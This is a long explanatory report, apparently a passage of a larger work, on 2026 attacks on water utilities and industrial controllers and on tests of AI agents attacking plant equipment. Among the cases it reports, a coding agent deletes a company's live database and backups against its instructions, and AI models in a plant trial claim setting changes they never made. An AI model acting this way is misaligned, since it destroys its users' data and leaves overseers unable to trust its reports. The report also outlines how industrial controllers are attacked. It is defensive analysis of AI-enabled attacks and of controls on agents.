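Estimates of the scale grew during August. By 30 July, the FBI and EPA knew of incidents in at least seven states. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026) cites sources who put the number at 12 or more. On 21 August, CISA said it had observed malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water systems during July. SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA* counts these systems as utilities, but one utility can own several exposed systems. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (2026) adds that the count does not show that one attacker was behind every incident.

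For comparison, the security company Waterfall counted 57 cyberattacks with physical consequences in the whole of 2025. Such a count can include only attacks that someone has recognised and made public. The December 2025 stoppage at the smaller Polish heat plant, for example, did not become public until the following August. The total also depends on what counts as one attack, so the July campaign could add either one or several dozen to the 2026 figure. A two-hour stoppage in a small town counts the same as a week-long refinery shutdown, so the total is a poor measure of how much harm attackers did.

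### How the attackers got in

The attackers connected to controllers over the internet and changed their network addresses and passwords. Operators could no longer monitor the controllers and in some cases could not run the attached equipment. According to the FBI and EPA, the effect at each site depended on the model of controller, whether it ran equipment or only monitored it, and whether staff could switch to manual operation. A utility could lose water pressure if the affected controller ran a pump, but would lose only a reading on a screen if the device was used for monitoring.

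*CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that most of the affected systems were controllers, and that many were connected directly to a cellular modem with no firewall or gateway in between. Utilities use such modems because a water tower or pumping station may be miles from the nearest office. In its 30 July alert, CISA warned that even organisations with mature security should check for modems that operators, vendors or contractors had installed. A utility with a well-guarded office network can still have an exposed pump that nobody in the office knows about.

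The use of contractors may also explain how the attackers reached so many places in two days. The FBI and EPA noticed that outside firms had set up similar networks for several victims. An attacker who gets into one such network can repeat the same steps at the firm's other customers.

The official findings point to exposure and weak access control as the main causes of the attacks. The FBI and EPA notice does not attribute them to any particular software flaw. Some early coverage discussed known flaws in Rockwell Automation controllers, which the attackers targeted in July. Tenable discusses one flaw at length but distinguishes it from the method used in July.

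At least one organisation found discrepancies in the controller programs at several sites and reported that someone had altered them. This is more worrying than a lockout, which operators notice quickly, because an altered program may run for weeks before it does any harm.

### The case for blaming Iran

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 31 July that US intelligence agencies had assessed Iran as the likely attacker, according to several officials. As of late August, the authorities had not formally attributed the campaign to anyone, according to CPO Magazine. The FBI and EPA notice refers only to "malicious cyber actors". DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*, reported that a memo to the water industry mentioned Iran but presented no direct evidence about Minnesota.

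Iran had a motive because it had been at war with the United States since 28 February. It also had a record of attacking water systems. *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists earlier attacks in Israel and the United States, including an attempt in April 2020 to raise chlorine levels in Israeli water. CSIS calls the choice of controllers as targets "another giveaway".

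The last point is weak evidence. The attackers in Poland also targeted controllers, and the British government and the European Union blamed Russia for that. Tenable reports that more than 60 activist hacking groups have adopted the techniques of CyberAv3ngers, a group that US agencies link to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Those groups are aligned with Iran, so if one of them carried out the attacks, Iran's supporters would still be responsible, but it would be harder to show that the government ordered them. Iranian involvement is plausible but unproven on the public evidence.

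### The advisory on Iranian-affiliated attackers

US agencies have been more definite about an earlier series of attacks. They first published *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) on 7 April and updated it on 22 July, four days before the Minnesota attacks began. The FBI, CISA, NSA and four other bodies assess that a group affiliated with Iran had been disrupting controllers in local government, water and energy since at least March. In a few cases, the attacks disrupted operations and caused financial loss.

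The group connected to exposed controllers from rented servers, using the programming software that the manufacturers supply to engineers. It copied the project files, which contain the controllers' programs, and altered or deleted parts of them. It also falsified data on operators' screens. At one American site, the replacement program kept the equipment working but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits.

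The attackers at Petro Rabigh, who wanted something similar, needed malware written specially for a separate safety system. At the American site, the protective instructions were in an ordinary controller's program, so anyone who could change the program could override them. Changing the program would not have overridden a hard-wired interlock.

The agencies say the changes allowed systems "to enter unsafe conditions without notifying operators". They do not say whether any system reached a dangerous state, and they report no injuries or damaged machinery. In the July update, they warned that the group was probably looking for controllers from other manufacturers, since it had already targeted Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and Siemens.

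### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

On 19 August the US agencies NSA, CISA, the FBI, EPA and the Department of Energy issued *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). They had observed attackers using AI to write scripts from public information about Siemens controllers. The attackers used internet scanning services to look for exposed devices, and disguised their scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The targets were mainly in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

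The scripts could read and change data in the controllers, and the agencies had seen the attackers do both. The agencies think the attackers were probably exploring targets, testing what their tools could do and preparing for later disruption. Of the five links, the attackers had completed entry, takeover and reach, and at least some controllers had apparently accepted commands. The agencies do not report a physical effect.

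The advisory also warns that tampering with interlocks or emergency shutdowns could stop production, damage equipment and injure staff. This concern is reasonable because companies use some of the targeted models as safety controllers, but the warning describes possible consequences. It does not identify a country or give the number of victims.

The agencies also say AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write working attack scripts. They publish no measurements to support this and do not explain how they recognised the scripts as AI-generated. The claim fits Dragos's estimate of how much time Claude saved in Monterrey. The August advisory goes beyond that case because it describes AI-written code that communicates with the controllers themselves.

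An attacker who can change a value in a controller may not know what the value does, and documents leaked from a supplier could help them find out. In August a ransomware group called Barracuda published what it said were nearly 850,000 files from Micro-Comm, a Kansas company that supplies controllers to the water industry. Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs told SC Media that attackers could now give such engineering documents to an AI model that lacks safeguards and get tools built for one manufacturer's equipment, though this is a prediction. Micro-Comm said the files contained no customer passwords or remote-access details, according to Viakoo's *Daily OT Security News* (2026). The FBI regarded the theft as opportunistic and separate from the water campaign.

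#### Whether AI had a part in July

The advisory on Siemens controllers does not mention the July attacks, which hit a different manufacturer's equipment, and the FBI and EPA notice on those attacks does not mention AI. CPO Magazine's article on the July campaign says that attackers often use AI to generate scripts, but does not link a specific script to a specific water system. Tenable notes that OpenAI caught CyberAv3ngers, one suspected group, using ChatGPT for research and debugging in 2024. This is weak evidence that AI was used in the July attacks, because by 2026 a great many people who write software had used it.

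The attackers would not have needed AI either. Changing a password on an unguarded device takes little expertise, and an ordinary script can repeat the change at many sites. AI might have saved them some time. The physical effects in July are evidence of how exposed the controllers were, but we can learn almost nothing from them about what AI adds.

### A chain with two links left

The intruders in Ukraine and Monterrey started in office networks and had to find a way into the plant from there. Each stage gave defenders a chance to notice them or block their next step.

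An exposed controller without a password removes most of those chances, because connecting to it completes the first three links at once and leaves only a command and its physical effect. A password adds a third obstacle, although a factory default is a weak one. The attack doesn't require anyone in the utility's office to open an email or make a mistake, and security software on the office computers won't detect it because the attacker never touches them.

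The attackers can also do some damage without the plant knowledge that Assante and Lee describe as the main difficulty of their second stage. They can lock operators out of a controller without understanding the pump it runs. The effect then depends partly on luck, which probably helps explain why the same method caused a boil-water notice in one place and a missing reading in another.

An exposed controller can also give an attacker some of the knowledge needed for a more precise attack. Its project file records how engineers programmed it for that site, and the Iranian-affiliated group copied such files before changing them. An attacker still has to understand the program, but a language model can help explain it.

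### Taking controllers off the internet

The first recommendation in the FBI and EPA notice is to disconnect controllers from the public internet. This is usually the cheapest control point in the chain because it stops an attack before its first step and does not require a new controller. It also protects old devices that no longer receive security updates, and it works the same way whether the attacker is an Iranian officer, a teenager or an AI agent.

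Tenable cites a count by the internet-scanning company Censys, which in April 2026 found 5,219 devices worldwide that answered over the internet and identified themselves as Rockwell Automation equipment. Of these, 3,891 were in the United States, and a disproportionate share used cellular networks. The count covers one manufacturer and many industries, and does not show how many of the devices could move physical equipment. Still, it suggests that the remaining work is manageable, because finding and disconnecting a few thousand devices is far easier than protecting the office passwords of every water company.

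If utilities that rely on remote access disconnect their controllers, they may have to send someone to a pumping station to change a setting, or pay for a secure gateway, a guarded computer through which every remote connection must pass. The agencies recommend a second login step at the gateway and rules that let a controller communicate only with the few devices it needs. Owners must first find the connections, so the agencies advise them to inventory their controllers and ask contractors about remote access, because a contractor may be the only one who knows that a modem exists.

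The FBI and EPA advise utilities to consider private mobile networks, which keep field equipment off the public internet. But attackers reached the smaller Polish heat plant through such a network, so a private network helps only if it also isolates the devices on it from one another.

If a controller has to stay reachable, staff can leave its key switch in the "Run" position, but they should check the program first, because the switch will also lock in any changes an attacker has made. The FBI and EPA also recommend comparing the running program with a known good copy and checking that backups are clean before restoring them. The August advisory adds recommendations to install security updates and set up alerts for any change made outside planned maintenance.

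### Manual operation

When the controls failed in July, utilities shut down the affected computers and sent people to run the equipment by hand, according to American University's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems and Why Utilities Are So Vulnerable*. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports that most of them kept operating this way. Manual operation is a last layer of defence because it only limits what attackers achieve once they have control.

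Water systems suit manual operation better than many industrial plants do, because gravity keeps up the pressure from a water tower for a while after the pumps stop, while a chemical process can get out of hand in seconds or minutes. According to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants*, Braham's tower usually holds about two days' supply, and the city had its plant running again after 90 minutes, slightly sooner than other accounts suggest. The two-day estimate assumes a full tower and ordinary demand, and a large fire or a burst main could empty the tower much faster.

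Staff have less time to respond when a sewage pump stops, because the sewage keeps arriving. Lift stations pump waste water up to a higher pipe so that it can continue downhill. Plymouth, a city of about 80,000 people, switched 14 of these stations and two water towers to manual operation. Suppose that a worker had to visit each of the 16 sites every four hours, and that each visit took half an hour including the drive. The 96 daily visits would take 48 hours of work, or six people on eight-hour shifts, not counting repairs to the controllers. A city might manage this for several days by cancelling other work and paying overtime, but a town with two water operators could not do it for long, even with far fewer sites.

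No public source gives a general limit on how long a water utility can operate manually. CISA reported "sustained manual operations" at some utilities but not how many days they lasted. The limit depends on how many sites need attention, how much storage each has, and whether neighbouring utilities can lend staff. Repairs can also take much longer than restoring service, as the Ukrainian electricity companies found.

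Manual operation also requires equipment that staff can run without the controller. A pump needs a local switch that bypasses the controller, and the operator needs a gauge that does not depend on it. Staff also have to know which valves to open and in what order, and those who have spent years monitoring an automated system may have forgotten this or never learned it. The FBI and EPA therefore advise utilities to test manual operation, backups and standby systems routinely. These tests can reveal problems before an emergency, such as a hand valve that has rusted shut or a procedure known only to someone who has retired.

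Staff will switch to manual operation only if they know something is wrong. In July they found out quickly because the attackers had locked them out. At the sites in the April advisory, the attackers falsified the screens and disabled alarms, so operators could have kept trusting the automatic controls while the process drifted out of its safe range. Protection against that kind of attack has to come from things the controller cannot alter, such as a mechanical relief valve, a separate pressure gauge that someone reads every day, or a water sample tested by hand.

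## The Forescout experiment: an AI model and an industrial controller

In August 2026, US agencies warned that AI was reducing the skill needed to attack Siemens controllers, but they published no measurements. On 1 September, the security company Forescout published measurements from its own test. Its researchers had Claude adapt a known attack on one industrial controller to work on a similar model. Claude succeeded with a great deal of help from a researcher, and later destroyed the controller by mistake.

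### Eight and a half hours and $535.74

In earlier research, Forescout had developed the original attack, which let an attacker run their own program on the controller. This can give more control than changing settings through the manufacturer's software. The second controller was different enough internally that a researcher had to rework the attack, which they did with Claude over a series of sessions. Claude had the original attack, a copy of the second controller's built-in software, analysis tools and a real controller to test on.

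The early sessions used Claude Sonnet 4.6. One produced an attack that did not work, and later attempts only crashed the controller. The researcher then switched to Claude Opus 4.6, which could process five times as much text at once. Claude spent much of the project on wrong theories, and the researcher had to redirect it from approaches that were not working and supply technical details. Daniel dos Santos, who leads research at Forescout's laboratory, told Cybersecurity Dive that Claude "needed the researcher's help to focus on what to exploit and how".

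The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days. Once Claude had solved the main problem, it produced two harmless demonstrations in only 12 minutes. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* gives the cost as "just $535.74", but that covers only the model fees for the final stage, not the earlier sessions or the researcher's time.

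The researcher next asked Claude to extend the attack into a tool for controlling the controller remotely. While testing programs, Claude wrote to the controller's permanent memory, and the controller never worked again. Forescout mentions no pump or motor in the set-up, so the experiment covers the command link of the attack chain but does not show how the attack would affect a physical process.

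Forescout concedes that without AI, the same researcher might have adapted the attack sooner, at lower cost, and still had a working controller. Nobody ran that comparison, so the experiment doesn't show that AI saved an expert any work or that a beginner could have done it. The models were also soon outdated. *Firmware to Root in 30 Minutes* (Zaltzman, 2026) describes how an agent reproduced known attacks on refrigeration controllers, and a later laboratory test by the consulting firm Booz Allen also went better.

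An ordinary customer might not have got as far with Claude. Forescout says in a separate announcement that Anthropic blocks this kind of work by default and adjusts the block for verified security researchers, including Forescout's. In its account of the experiment, Forescout does not mention whether the researcher had that access.

The failed attempts repeatedly crashed the controller, which defenders could detect. Forescout recommends treating repeated crashes and unexpected outgoing messages as early signs of an attack. It also advises owners not to ignore a controller weakness just because it looks hard to exploit.

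### Damage without an attacker

Claude destroyed the controller while doing what the researcher had asked. Forescout considers such accidents, in which an authorised agent takes a wrong action on a physical system, a more immediate risk than an agent deciding on its own to attack a controller.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, had already suffered a similar accident with the same model in April 2026. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single request, which caused a 30-hour outage.

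The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details. It tried to fix this itself with a credential that was meant for one limited function but carried broad permissions, as Techzine reports from Crane's account. It also had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone asked for them, according to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026). The instructions did not stop the agent because nothing outside the model enforced them.

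AI agents also make mistakes on real plants. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let AI models change settings on an air-handling plant in South Korea that dries air for a test chamber. The models had to raise the humidity or temperature slightly, and they reached the target in 12 of 14 runs. This is one of the few successful trials of a language model on live industrial equipment.

Every command passed through separate software that the model could not change. This software checked whether the run allowed changes to that setting, whether the value was in range, how large and how frequent the changes were, and whether a person had recently adjusted the plant. It refused 25 of 61 commands. Fifteen were for settings the run did not allow, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one made too large a change in a single step. The models had not been told which setting they could use,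 so many refusals came from finding this out by trial and error. Joo and Kim do not estimate how many refused commands would have done harm.

The models' reports were less reliable than their control of the plant. In at least four runs, they reported changes they never made. In one of these, the model issued no commands for over three hours but reported five changes. When it detected that the setting had not moved, it attributed this to a problem with the plant.

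### Controls for agents with permission to act

#### Testing away from the plant

Forescout's experiment destroyed one controller in a test environment without disrupting any town's water supply. A simulator avoids even that loss, because an engineer can reset it after every mistake, but it reproduces only what its makers included. It might show that a new setpoint overheats a tank and still miss the kind of memory error that destroyed Forescout's device. Engineers therefore need to test changes to a controller's built-in software on a real spare. The test environment also has to be properly separated from live systems, since the PocketOS agent started in a test environment and still reached the live database.

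#### Reading by default

An agent that looks for faults needs to read the plant's sensors but not to change anything. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) describes an assistant for controller programming with four levels of access. At the lowest level it only gives advice, and at the next it displays code. An engineer has to start the compiler, which checks the code and prepares it to run. The engineer also has to confirm before any program goes to the controller.

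Read-only access works only if the agent's credential does not permit writing, and the weak point at PocketOS was a credential that did. Even with a read-only credential, the agent should not search a control network freely, because searching can disrupt the network.

If an agent needs write access, its limits should be set in software it cannot alter. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an agent that runs a coating machine. The machine's control program sets the limits, and a person must authorise certain changes of material. The designers have not tested these limits against deliberate attack, so the system provides evidence only about unintentional errors. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of agents that manage computer networks, also concludes that reliability depends critically on the controls around the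 model, especially once the model can make changes.

#### Backups and spare parts

The request that deleted PocketOS's database also deleted its backups, so backups need to be stored where the agent's credentials give it no access. Good backups got the smaller Polish heat plant running again quickly, but they would not have helped in the Forescout experiment, because a saved program is useless without a working controller to load it onto. Plants therefore need spare controllers too, although neither backups nor spare controllers will repair physical damage such as a burst pipe.

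#### Approval for what cannot be undone

People tire of approving every command, so it makes sense to require their approval only for actions that can't be undone, such as erasing a controller's firmware or releasing a chemical. Raising a setpoint wouldn't need approval, because an operator can lower it again.

Someone has to draw up the list of irreversible actions in advance, and Forescout's accident shows why this is difficult. The dangerous write was one of many similar tests, and a person approving each one might have let it through. Hardware that blocks writes to permanent memory would have been safer. Forescout says that stronger separation between the controller's services and its hardware could also have reduced the damage.

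Software can also check an action before a person sees it. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a system for handling plant faults that checks each proposed action against interlocks, operating limits and the physics of the process, and uses a safe fallback if no plan passes. The person approving the action should check the actual command and the plant's instruments, because Joo and Kim's models sometimes misreported both.

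### Knowing what to break

In August 2026 the Russian security company Kaspersky made a version of Assante and Lee's argument that intruders also need to understand the process they attack. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026) describes many recent attempts on industrial systems as "timid, lazy, or clumsy", although they were becoming more frequent.

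Kaspersky contrasts them with an attack on an Israeli food plant, in which the intruders showed considerable understanding of industrial refrigeration. They interfered with the valves, causing liquid refrigerant to flood and destroy the compressors. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Kaspersky also contrasts them with fast16, malware from 2005 that researchers identified only in 2026. It introduced small errors into simulations of nuclear explosions, which required extensive knowledge of weapon design.

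Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* argues that a shortage of knowledge has kept destructive attacks rare. It says that sending a command to a controller has been easy for years and plenty of people want to destroy a plant, but few have worked in an industry long enough to know how. Kaspersky expects AI to make up for that shortage before long, partly because industrial companies now bring their own engineering problems to public models.

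#### ZionSiphon

The usual example of an attack without this knowledge is ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. It was supposed to tamper with chlorine doses and water pressure, according to The Hacker News (2026), which dates the first known sample to 29 June 2025. It could spread on USB drives, but an error in the code that checked whether it had reached a target made it delete itself, and the code meant to change the chlorine and pressure only added text to a settings file.

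Analysts disagree about how close it came to causing damage. Darktrace, which published the first analysis, thought a working version could have done real damage. Dragos' *ZionSiphon* rejects this and finds little or no knowledge of desalination in the code. Nozomi Networks' *ZionSiphon* also finds that the code doesn't reflect the understanding needed to cause a physical effect.

ZionSiphon is a weaker example than it looks, because a programming error stopped it before its makers' ignorance of waterworks could matter. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* treats it as a possible prototype or psychological operation, in which case its makers may not have needed it to work. Dragos believes someone used a language model to write it. If so, a model from mid-2025 or earlier did not give this user the missing knowledge, though later models may do better.

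#### Cases that do not fit

Attackers have caused physical effects without knowing much about the physical process. In April 2026 a student in Taiwan stopped four high-speed trains for 48 minutes by sending a false alarm over the railway's radio system. The student needed to understand only the radio system, because the trains were designed to brake when they received such an alarm. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity Q2 2026* (2026) describes this case along with a burst water main in Køge, Denmark, and altered equipment settings at waterworks in five Polish towns. It puts much of the blame for attackers' access on utilities that spend too little on security.

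The two explanations can both be true if they apply to different kinds of harm. The July attackers in the United States needed little more than exposed controllers to stop pumps. Wrecking a chosen machine or defeating a safety system usually takes engineering knowledge, though an intruder who changes settings at random may occasionally break something. Help Net Security offers no evidence for its claim that the wish to destroy plants is common.

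CyberScoop reports that Dragos has counted fewer than ten publicly known malware samples that can threaten industrial control systems. This fits the idea that knowledge of how to attack these systems is scarce, but the count leaves out attackers who use a plant's own software, as they did in Ukraine.

### How much of the knowledge models can supply

Forescout's experiment does not show whether an AI model can understand an industrial process, because Claude only needed to understand the internals of the controller. Help Net Security argues that by recognising the industrial server in Monterrey, Claude supplied "exactly the ingredient" that attackers had lacked, but recognising a server does not require knowledge of the process behind it, such as which pump to stop.

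*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the question more directly. It connected four commercial controllers to simulated tanks and heaters and gave AI agents network access, a description of the process and a harmful state to bring about. The agents did not know how the controllers were programmed or which stored values mattered, so they had to find out by trying things and watching the readings. Five models made 48 attempts each.

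| How far the agent got | Runs out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the controller's service | 191 |
| Read valid data from the controller | 142 |
| Changed a value that affected the process | 137 |
| Kept the process in an abnormal state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

OpenAI's GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, and the next best model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, succeeded in 15. Many agents failed early because they could not communicate with an unfamiliar controller. In another 62 runs, agents made a relevant change but could not hold the harmful state, because the control program kept correcting the process or the tanks affected one another. When agents in a matched set of runs saw more detailed readings, their success rate after a relevant change rose from 44.2% to 64.0%.

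These results weaken the argument that attackers' lack of knowledge will protect industrial plants. An agent can work out part of what it needs during the attack, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar equipment slows an attacker but should not be relied on as lasting protection.

The test was also easier than a real attack would be. The agents were told which state to aim for, whereas much of what the refrigeration attackers had to know was what would ruin a compressor. The processes were simple, the controllers accepted changes freely, and no operator was there to notice the experiments and intervene. Zhou and colleagues did not measure damage or test independent safety equipment, so thirty seconds in a simulated danger zone does not show that real equipment would break.

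Joo and Kim's work suggests that the rest of the knowledge would come from a written description of the particular plant. Before letting models control the air-handling plant, Joo and Kim asked them to interpret its readings and diagnose past incidents. With only the names and units on the plant's display, the models avoided the most tempting mistake in 60.5% of attempts. This rose to 80.2% with a written description of the plant. A small model with the description scored higher overall than the largest one without it. The description helped mainly when it contained the information a task required, so general training had not taught the models this plant's peculiarities.

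Owners should therefore protect a plant's drawings, controller programs and fault records as carefully as passwords. Zhou and colleagues also recommend that permission to see detailed readings not automatically include permission to change the process. They found that protections triggered by a single extreme reading missed some dangerous combinations, and they propose independent safety mechanisms that nobody can change through the connection used for the ordinary controls.

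## The Booz Allen laboratory test: AI agents and a robot arm

In October 2026 the American consulting firm Booz Allen reported a test in which AI models broke into a laboratory copy of a factory network and moved a real robot arm. The models met every objective the firm had set, mostly by using default passwords and the equipment's own commands. The test was larger than the earlier ones, in which Zhou and colleagues tested AI agents on simulated tanks and Forescout's researcher worked with Claude on one controller at a time.

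### The laboratory and the instructions

The testbed in Chantilly, Virginia, was isolated from other networks. It contained hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, a SCADA platform, sensors, the robot arm and a motor drive, which controls the power going to a motor (Pogorelec, 2026, *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*). Booz Allen had arranged the devices in layered zones like those of a working factory, so an intruder at the outer edge had to cross several boundaries to reach the machinery.

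The operators told the models only the subnet boundaries, which are the ranges of network addresses for each part of the testbed. They supplied no program code, engineering documents or advice on industrial equipment. The models presumably also received the goal of each test, but they had to work out what each device was and what it controlled. Zhou and colleagues' agents had more help because they started with a description of the process.

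### Eight objectives and 16 minutes

Across the tests, the models mapped the network, matched equipment to known weaknesses, wrote working attack code and got into the systems that run production. In the last test, a model found the robot arm, took administrative control of it and moved it.

A result of eight objectives out of eight may include failed attempts, because an objective met on the tenth try would count the same as one met on the first. Pogorelec does not give the number of attempts, which matters to a defender because each failure is another chance to notice the intruder.

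In one run that Pogorelec describes, a model was active in the control zone just over 16 minutes after it got through the network's outer boundary. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) gives the same figure for the time from a perimeter compromise to the control network. Neither account presents it as the time needed to move the arm, and it may leave out the time spent finding a way through the perimeter. The figure comes from a single run, which may have been the fastest.

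Even so, 16 minutes is very short for work of this kind. According to Pogorelec, one run combined exploration, research, writing attack code and fixing errors, which used to take several specialists days. Like Dragos's figure for Monterrey, this is an estimate, not based on timing a human team on the same testbed. The months that intruders spent in Ukraine are a poor comparison because they were trying to stay hidden and prepare a strike on three companies at once.

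Moving the arm completed the last of the five links, physical effect, but this was easy because any movement was enough. An unexpected movement could injure someone standing beside the arm. The test is good evidence that models can reach and operate a machine, but much weaker evidence that they can cause a chosen kind of damage, which Assante and Lee considered the harder part.

### Human approval before any movement

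The test rules required the models to pause for a person's approval before anything physical happened, which protected the laboratory and its staff. A real attacker would approve the movement or leave out the pause, so the rule would not protect a factory.

A factory can install a similar check on its own side. For example, a machine could hold any remote start command until somebody standing next to it presses a button. The attacker can't remove that check by changing the AI model or its instructions. It suits commands that staff rarely send, such as restarting an arm after a shutdown, but would be impractical for a pump whose speed changes every few minutes.

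### What the defences did

The testbed had firewalls, segmentation and endpoint tools, which are security programs that watch individual computers. Pogorelec reports that these defences "slowed the models or flagged unusual activity", but does not say which caused delays and which raised alerts. Firewalls and segmentation mainly block connections, while endpoint tools mainly detect suspicious programs, though a firewall's record of refused connections can also serve as an alarm. None of these defences kept the models from their objectives, because the models often switched methods or found another route.

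An alert helps only if a person or a program acts on it. At the large Polish heat plant, the security software detected that files were being destroyed and automatically stopped it. No one is reported to have responded to the alerts in the Booz Allen test, so the models had time to try something else. A plant could set its alarms to cut the connection between its office and control networks automatically, provided the controls can run without the office network. A false alarm would leave managers unable to monitor production for a while, but the machinery would keep running.

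Two pieces of equipment also blocked commands after the models had got through the network defences. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in another case a local setting blocked a remote attempt to start a motor. Both commands were blocked at the last point before a physical effect.

Many motor drives can be set to local control, in which they obey the panel on the machine and ignore start commands from the network. This protects a mechanic whose hands are inside the machine, and it also keeps an intruder from starting the drive remotely unless they can change the setting. They may be able to do so if the setting is stored in software, but a physical switch, like the key switch on a controller, requires a person at the machine. Pogorelec does not specify which kind the test involved.

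A machine can nearly always reject a start command safely, but rejecting a stop command may be unsafe, for example when an operator needs to stop a motor remotely because a belt has caught fire. Attackers can also aim to cause a stop, and Pogorelec mentions a British gas-turbine plant that attackers knocked offline for four days in 2026. One solution is to give the machine an emergency stop with its own wiring. Engineers can then require confirmation for ordinary stop commands from the network, and operators can still stop the machine quickly to prevent an accident.

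### One gateway, fourteen devices

For plant designers, the most useful finding from the test is that one SCADA gateway had live sessions with fourteen industrial devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. A SCADA gateway is a computer that passes readings from controllers to the operators' screens and carries the operators' commands back. It keeps its connections open and stays logged in so that it can do this without delay.

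Anyone who took over the gateway could therefore reach all fourteen devices without breaking into each one. A strong password on each controller would not have helped, because the gateway was already logged in. The controllers had no obvious way to distinguish an intruder's commands from an operator's, since both came from the same trusted computer. The model also identified the option of sending real commands while showing false information on the operators' screens.

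The fourteen devices belonged to two process cells, groups of equipment that each carry out one part of production. Dividing a plant into cells is supposed to keep problems in one from spreading to another. The shared gateway undid much of that separation because it could command devices in both cells. A network diagram might still show the cells as properly separated, with the gateway drawn as ordinary supporting equipment.

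Designers can reduce what an intruder gains from such a computer in several ways.

- Each cell can have its own gateway, so that taking over one gives no access to the other cell. The two gateways need different passwords, or the same break-in will work twice.
- Sessions can be read-only wherever the operators only need to see a value. If four of the fourteen devices needed remote commands, an intruder could read all fourteen but change only four.
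- The controllers can keep their own limits on what they accept, including from the gateway.
- Especially dangerous commands can require a fresh login from a particular person, instead of relying on the session that is already open.

These measures cost money and are inconvenient. Separate gateways add computers that need updates, and operators like to see the whole plant on one screen. A plant can keep that overview by sending copies of the readings from both cells to a display that cannot issue commands.

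The Ukrainian electricity companies had a similar problem when control of one workstation let the intruders control every substation a company ran. In both cases, the number of machines at risk depended on how many the owner had made controllable from one place. An inventory of controllers alone would not show this, so owners also need a list of which computers can send commands to which machines.

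### How far the result applies to real plants

The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, the standard formats the equipment uses to exchange readings and commands. A skilled engineer could have done the same. Default passwords are common enough in real plants for the test to be realistic, as the attackers in Poland showed. But the test shows little about how the models would have done in a factory where staff had changed every password and removed unneeded connections. In Monterrey, Claude failed to get past one login page because it could not guess the password.

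The test apparently had no live defenders, which also made the models' task easier. Staff who saw the alerts could have disconnected a computer, changed a password or sent someone to the robot arm, but the run took 16 minutes, so they might have reacted too late. A test with a defending team could have measured whether they would respond in time.

Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells protection, so it benefits from both an alarming test and an impressive defence. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 security assessments of industrial systems and three laboratories for this work. In September the firm had published a separate report on AI attackers, based on tests of 18 American and Chinese models. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* says that the firm added a new product at the same time,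 and that its "counter AI playbooks" reduced autonomous attackers' success by more than 95% in testing. This commercial interest is a reason to want the number of attempts and an independent repeat of the robot arm test, though not a reason to doubt that the arm moved.

### Attack plans on paper

The security company Frenos measured a narrower ability by giving ten AI models information about possible industrial targets and asking them to work out the steps needed to achieve a particular objective. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that the research included nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts to construct a complete attack plan, an average of 252 attempts per model. Frenos did not name the models.

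| Models | Share of attempts that produced a successful plan |
|---|---|
| The best three | About 90% |
| Three that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Strongest American open-weight model | 5.2% |

Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the strongest succeeded in 36.2% of attempts. The three best planners must therefore all have been closed models, whose developers can still monitor how people use them. That advantage may not last, and Sabin thinks freely available models will eventually make such attacks easier.

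It is harder to explain why three frontier models scored lower than a model that anyone can download. They may have lacked the ability, or their safety training may have made them refuse some of the requests. The difference matters because an attacker may get round a refusal by rewording the request, while a lack of knowledge is harder to overcome. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without the models' names and the reasons for failure.

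A 36.2% success rate may also understate what an attacker could do by asking repeatedly. If each attempt independently had a 36.2% chance of producing a good plan, the chance of getting at least one in three attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.362)³, or about 74%. In practice the chance is probably lower, because a model that makes an error about a target is likely to repeat it. The attacker also has to recognise which plan is good. Someone with little knowledge of industrial systems might find out only by trying them, and Sabin notes that even a failed attempt can disrupt sensitive industrial equipment.

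Frenos co-founder Harry Thomas said the researchers had used a relatively simple set-up and that better tools around the models could have improved their results. Frenos also has a commercial interest, since it sells a way to assess plant security on a simulated copy of the network. A SANS webcast presented this method to potential users.

### Simulated networks

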